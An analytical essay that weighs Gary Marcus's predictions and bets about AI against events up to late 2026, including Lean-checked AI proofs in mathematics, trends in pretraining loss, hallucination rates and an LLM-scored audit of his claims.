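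DeepMind's AlphaProof learned and searched for proofs in the formal language Lean. Together with a geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some took the system up to three days. In 2025 DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard, with 35 points out of 42, using language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access, and DeepMind said its model worked in natural language from start to finish. A startup called Harmonic also reported a gold-level score that year with a system built on Lean.

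Formal tools were one way to win a gold medal, but the two best-known systems did not use them during the contest. Neither company's account rules out formally checked proofs in the training data. Still, the result weakens AlphaProof as evidence that mathematics needs a hybrid system, since models working in prose overtook it within a year.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 of about 4,000 open problems the model had attempted. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts average computing use at the equivalent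 of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena post by the Imperial College mathematician Kevin Buzzard, around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. But in about 38 of 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Excluding such cases leaves roughly 250 results, about a third of the 722.

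In the release, OpenAI describes the Lean code as "formalizations" of the proofs and promises to add more "as we obtain them", which suggests that the model proved the theorems in prose and translated them into Lean afterwards. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so there is no sign that Lean checked those proofs, let alone guided the search for them. The three manuscripts withdrawn over a sign error also had no Lean code. This slightly favours formal checking, but it is only one error.

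Marcus replied the next day in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026). He wrote that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or else a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that would not generalize beyond mathematics. He complained that outsiders knew nothing about the architecture, the training or the failure rate. He was wrong about the failure rate, since OpenAI had published the number of problems attempted, but right about the training, which could have relied heavily on Lean without outsiders knowing.

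His second possibility might therefore describe how the model learned to find the proofs, but it isn't a good description of how the model found most of them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean specialists, who have no obvious motive to play Lean down, write that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

### The Riemann hypothesis

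Lean played a much larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, made the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. He published no readable version because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

A proof checker can confirm that code proves a statement, but people still have to check that it is the right statement. Buzzard's post on Xena gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The statement they make is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

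The Riemann proof avoids this problem because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the proof, reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the library's version. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged 175,187 modules that compiled without errors and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

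Lean almost certainly guided this work as well as checking it. It is hard to see how anyone could keep millions of lines of argument consistent without a machine rejecting the bad ones along the way.

In his post *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons not to generalize from it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. The work also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people had formalized over years. Medicine and business have no comparable resource. He likened the result to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, "an absolutely amazing use of brute force" that led to little else.

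He is right about the guidance, since Alpöge himself wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The point about Lean is reasonable too. But these explanations don't apply to OpenAI's manuscripts, most of which came from a single prompt and had no Lean code, so a sceptic who wants to discount both needs a separate argument for each.

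The Deep Blue comparison is weaker. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude handles many kinds of task, including writing software and answering questions about tax. Deep Blue also relied on search and evaluation rules that engineers had built for chess, which makes it a success for the symbolic tradition Marcus defends. The "brute force" description now looks poor as well. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The shorter proof is still long, and not necessarily one that people understand, but most of the original's length turned out to be unnecessary.

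The recent history of formalization also bears on who deserves the credit. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* describes a May 2026 paper in which Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into Lean, and which was full of errors. In September a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Both the models and the software coordinating them had improved, and Marcus could fairly claim some of the improvement in the software for his side. But Lean had existed for more than a decade without results like these, so the better explanation is that the hybrid needed both parts and the neural part had been the limiting one.

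Marcus's posts on Claude Code and on the Riemann proof are also in tension. In April he treated the symbolic component as a reason to move capital away from scaling, but in November he treated it as a reason to doubt that a success would spread. Both views can be true if symbolic software helps most where someone can build an exact checker, but that would vindicate him much more narrowly than he claimed in April.

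### Symbols inside the network

So far the symbols have been in separate software, but a network might also learn to manipulate symbols internally, without anyone building that in. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports that the Yale linguist Tom McCoy compares the way large models pick up symbolic structure from data to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a visible pattern only from a distance. If the analogy holds, finding only numbers and weights inside a model doesn't show that it has no symbols.

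A 2025 Princeton study offers more detailed evidence. Researchers gave open language models strings of arbitrary tokens in patterns such as ABA and ABB, much like the syllables Marcus played to infants in 1999. They found that some components inside the models replaced each token with a marker for its role in the pattern, others predicted which role came next, and later ones retrieved the token that filled it. This process is close to the textbook description of a variable, and the models learned it in training without anyone programming it.

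McCoy has also found evidence on the other side. In 2023 he and his colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The rule is the same in both cases, so a system that simply applied it would do equally well on both. OpenAI's o1 did better on such tasks but was still sensitive to how likely the answer was.

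These findings are compatible. A network can learn something like a variable, and the likelihood of the answer can still interfere when the network applies the rule. In that case, Marcus was right that reasoning needs variables, and the remaining argument for adding conventional software is that it makes fewer mistakes. That is a good argument, but a more ordinary one than the claim that networks can't have variables without conventional software.

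## How his predictions and bets have turned out

Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of his March 2022 essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws might stop holding and that the field might already be close to diminishing returns. These laws describe how a model's errors shrink in a regular way as its size, data and computing power grow. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and it was far better than anything available when he wrote, so the title was wrong if it meant that progress was about to stop.

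Marcus now describes the forecast in milder terms. In a review of his record at the start of 2025, he wrote that he had predicted pure scaling would "eventually start to run out", and counted that prediction as confirmed. He had already declared it confirmed in a November 2024 post, *CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns*, after The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

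In one sense, nobody disputed that returns would diminish. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and a group at OpenAI found that each tenfold increase in computing power cut a language model's prediction error by about 11%. Returns per dollar therefore shrink even if models follow this scaling law exactly. Marcus's claim of diminishing returns adds something only if models improved less than the law predicts, or if laboratories found that further scaling was no longer worth the money.

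The error is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before it is rewarded for correct answers. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that researchers calculate the loss on text the model has not seen by averaging −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

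The evidence for late 2024 is fairly good for Marcus. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) judged that GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, the largest known pretraining runs at the time, didn't seem that much better than models trained with far less computing power. But GPT-4.5 was the exception in OpenAI's loss figures. The bigger model did predict text better, though the improvement apparently wasn't worth what it cost.

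Marcus wrote in his title, though, that LLMs had reached diminishing returns, and LLMs were about to improve quickly by another route. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced six weeks after Marcus's post. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. On an index of this kind kept by the research group Epoch AI, the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to the group's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Anyone who took the November post as a forecast about language models in general would have been badly misled.

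### Pretraining since early 2026

Pretraining progress then sped up too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 against their release dates. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's loss has also been falling.

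This rules out a general stall. It doesn't show that scale alone caused the gain, because the chart's horizontal axis shows dates instead of computing power. Raschka would still like to see a version that uses computing power. A commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, scaling, better methods and catching up each explain part of the steep line.

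Better methods can greatly improve models without more computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that the newer data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and the newer designs 3.7 times. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text.

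Marcus can therefore accept the loss figures and still say that de Freitas was wrong to think only scale remained. But the figures count against his claim of a "wall", because they show improvement in a neural network trained to predict the next token, the method that was supposed to be hitting it.

There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. That change can't easily explain a break in 2026, but it might have hidden some earlier progress, since longer tokens are harder to predict. The flat stretch that favours Marcus would then be less flat than it looks.

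A sevenfold change in loss also doesn't mean that models' capabilities are growing seven times faster. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR researchers noted in December that two broader indices of capability show no such break. The researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, but this is only a hypothesis.

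### Hallucination rates

Every year, Marcus correctly predicts that nobody will find a robust solution to hallucination. His stronger claim, that nothing within the design of an LLM could fix it, has held up less well.

In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues blame hallucinations on scoring that rewards guessing, but they also give an argument that partly supports Marcus. A model that has only learned to imitate text has no pattern to go on for an arbitrary fact it has seen once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But this applies to a model straight out of pretraining, and later training can teach it to decline to answer.

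OpenAI published a comparison alongside the paper, using short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost all of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The newer model got no more questions right than the older one but gave about a third as many wrong answers.

A test by the firm Artificial Analysis isolates the same behaviour. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the test measures the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% in November 2025, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 50% in February 2026. Such a large drop in three months contradicts the idea that the architecture fixes the rate. But at 50% the problem is not solved, and a lawyer who wants a brief with no invented cases still has to check every citation.

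### His scores for 2024 and 2025

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven predictions for the year, and in his review he called all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible asterisk for o3. He then asked for a critique from Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted the year better. He gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1:

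| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score |
|---|---|
| 7–10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.25 of 7 |

Habryka's test is useful because it exposes predictions that could hardly fail, but the result depends on how he words the opposite of each prediction. For corporate adoption, his opposite was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest for any technology in American history. Habryka thought it was plainly among the fastest. Marcus objected that companies had run many trials, which he didn't count as adoption.

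They disagreed most about GPT-5, which Marcus had named as his yardstick. He deserves credit because it didn't appear in 2024, although a prediction market had given it a 76% chance in January. Habryka answered that reasoning models were a massive advance whatever OpenAI called them, and those models' later record supports him, so half a point is probably fair. Marcus also has a decent case on profits, because Habryka counted the chipmaker Nvidia and Marcus was talking about companies that build models. Allowing for both would bring his total to about four and a half, which is respectable but well short of seven.

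Marcus also listed misses. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would get another large funding round, and that AI misinformation had done less damage than he feared. His December 2022 prediction that people would start to die in incidents involving chatbots came true.

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 of them with high confidence, and later counted 16 of those 17 as correct. That count is plausible, but many of the predictions were that things would stay much the same. He predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, that power consumption would rise, that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce and that models would go on hallucinating. Most of these took little knowledge of chatbots to get right. He deserves more credit for forecasting that AGI would not arrive in 2025, because Elon Musk had predicted that AI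 would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of that year.

The headline score excludes the eight predictions he was less sure of. He thought 2025 "could well be" the year when valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's roughly tripled, to $500 billion. He also suggested, with low confidence, that generative AI might play an important part in a large-scale cyberattack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code against about thirty organizations.

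### The list for 2026 and the bubble

Marcus began his 2026 list by predicting that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. The prediction looks safe for 2026 by the ordinary definition of AGI. He added that hardly anyone would publicly disagree any more, a claim that looks weaker since the autumn's mathematical results.

His other forecasts are harder to score:

- He expected home robots to be "all demo and very little product". He set no threshold, so a company that delivered a few thousand robots could count for or against him.
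- He expected more work on alternatives such as neurosymbolic AI and world models, which are internal models of how an environment behaves. This looks right for world models, since Yann LeCun's startup AMI Labs raised about $1 billion for them in March. For neurosymbolic AI, the answer depends on whether the harness around a model counts.
- He predicted a growing backlash that would make AI an issue in the midterm elections for the first time. It did become one, but a political group backed by the AI industry had announced more than $100 million for those elections in August 2025, months before he wrote.
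- He wrote that Donald Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI, which no event in 2026 could contradict.

He also predicted that he would be less accurate than the year before, because the field was opening up to new ideas and might make genuine progress. It did make progress, but mostly through language models.

Marcus also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble and the moment when Wall Street began to lose confidence, though he allowed that valuations might rise first. Share prices fell in the autumn of 2026. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, put the six-month losses at 29% for Nvidia, 35% for the software company Oracle and 54% for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man?*, added that Oracle had lost about 61% since he declared "peak bubble" in September 2025.

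His prediction of a peak held up well for Oracle but not for Anthropic. He says Anthropic had hoped to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion and might now have to settle for $1.5 trillion. Even the lower figure is more than four times investors' valuation of the company in November 2025.

It is also unclear whether prices fell for his reasons. Since 2023 he has argued that AI companies use similar methods, that none can keep a technical lead, and that competition will therefore erode their profits. Some evidence supports this, including a TechCrunch report, quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. But Marcus says the profits were missing all along, so their absence can't explain why prices rose for three years and then dropped in a few weeks. To explain the timing, he points to the midterms and to Nvidia, where an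 interim chief executive, Colette Kress, had replaced Jensen Huang and seemed less willing to finance other AI companies. His economic argument may explain why the industry depended so heavily on Nvidia's money, but it didn't predict when that money would stop coming, and he admits that the high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

### The bets

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, has much clearer terms. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks for AI to do by then. If a panel of judges finds that AI systems can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus and Brundage write that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not a lack of confidence on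 Marcus's part.

The bet is still open. The tasks for AI include following the plots of a new film and a new novel, writing biographies and legal briefs without inventing anything, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. AI must also convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a machine can check, which it is probably close to doing after this autumn's work in Lean. The remaining three tasks are to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, all with little or no human help. OpenAI's single-prompt proofs could arguably count as the discovery, if the judges accept mathematics.

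Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If the judges reject the book and the screenplay, AI must complete every other task, including writing the briefs and biographies without hallucinations. The outcome could easily depend on reliability, which is the issue Marcus would choose.

Marcus had offered Musk a bet on easier terms in 2022, after Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. That June, Fortune published the enlarged offer from Marcus and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa, with $500,000 at stake, but Musk never accepted. Under Marcus's version, Musk would have won if AI could do three of five tasks by the end of 2029. Four resembled tasks in the later bet, and the fifth was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

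In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Miles Brundage, according to the page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The same page put the chance that AI would complete more than two of Marcus's earlier tasks before 2030 at 96%. The forecasters expected him to win one bet and lose the other, mostly because of how much he had required AI to do in each.

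Christian Szegedy, a co-founder of xAI who works on AI for mathematics, has recalled another bet with Marcus, from October 2022. Its terms are unconfirmed, so it can't count as a win for either man.

### An audit of 2,218 claims

In March 2026, Dave Goldblatt published *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, the largest attempt to score Marcus's record. Goldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of the newsletter's posts and judge each against the evidence as of March 2. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and his specific, technical claims were the most accurate.

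Language models did all the scoring, and no person verified the verdicts. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored on frontpage, Goldblatt said the main figures came from Claude's judgment, without a published table of evidence for each claim. ChatGPT's separate check drew on AI companies' documentation, a poor source for checking claims that those companies are in trouble. Goldblatt admitted that having an LLM score claims about LLMs is circular and that he had no clean answer. He invited readers to spot-check the data, and one replied that he was asking other people to do the work he had skipped.

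Even if every claim were scored correctly, the overall accuracy rate would still give minor claims as much weight as major ones. Suppose a writer says ninety times that chatbots make mistakes and ten times that the industry will collapse within a year. If the industry thrives, the writer is 90% accurate but has misled anyone who acted on the forecast. A commenter in the same discussion suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true remark would count for less when it supports a false conclusion. That would be a better audit, though someone would have to decide what each post was arguing.

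Goldblatt's verdicts predate both the fall in AI shares and the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Those two events would probably move Marcus's score in opposite directions.
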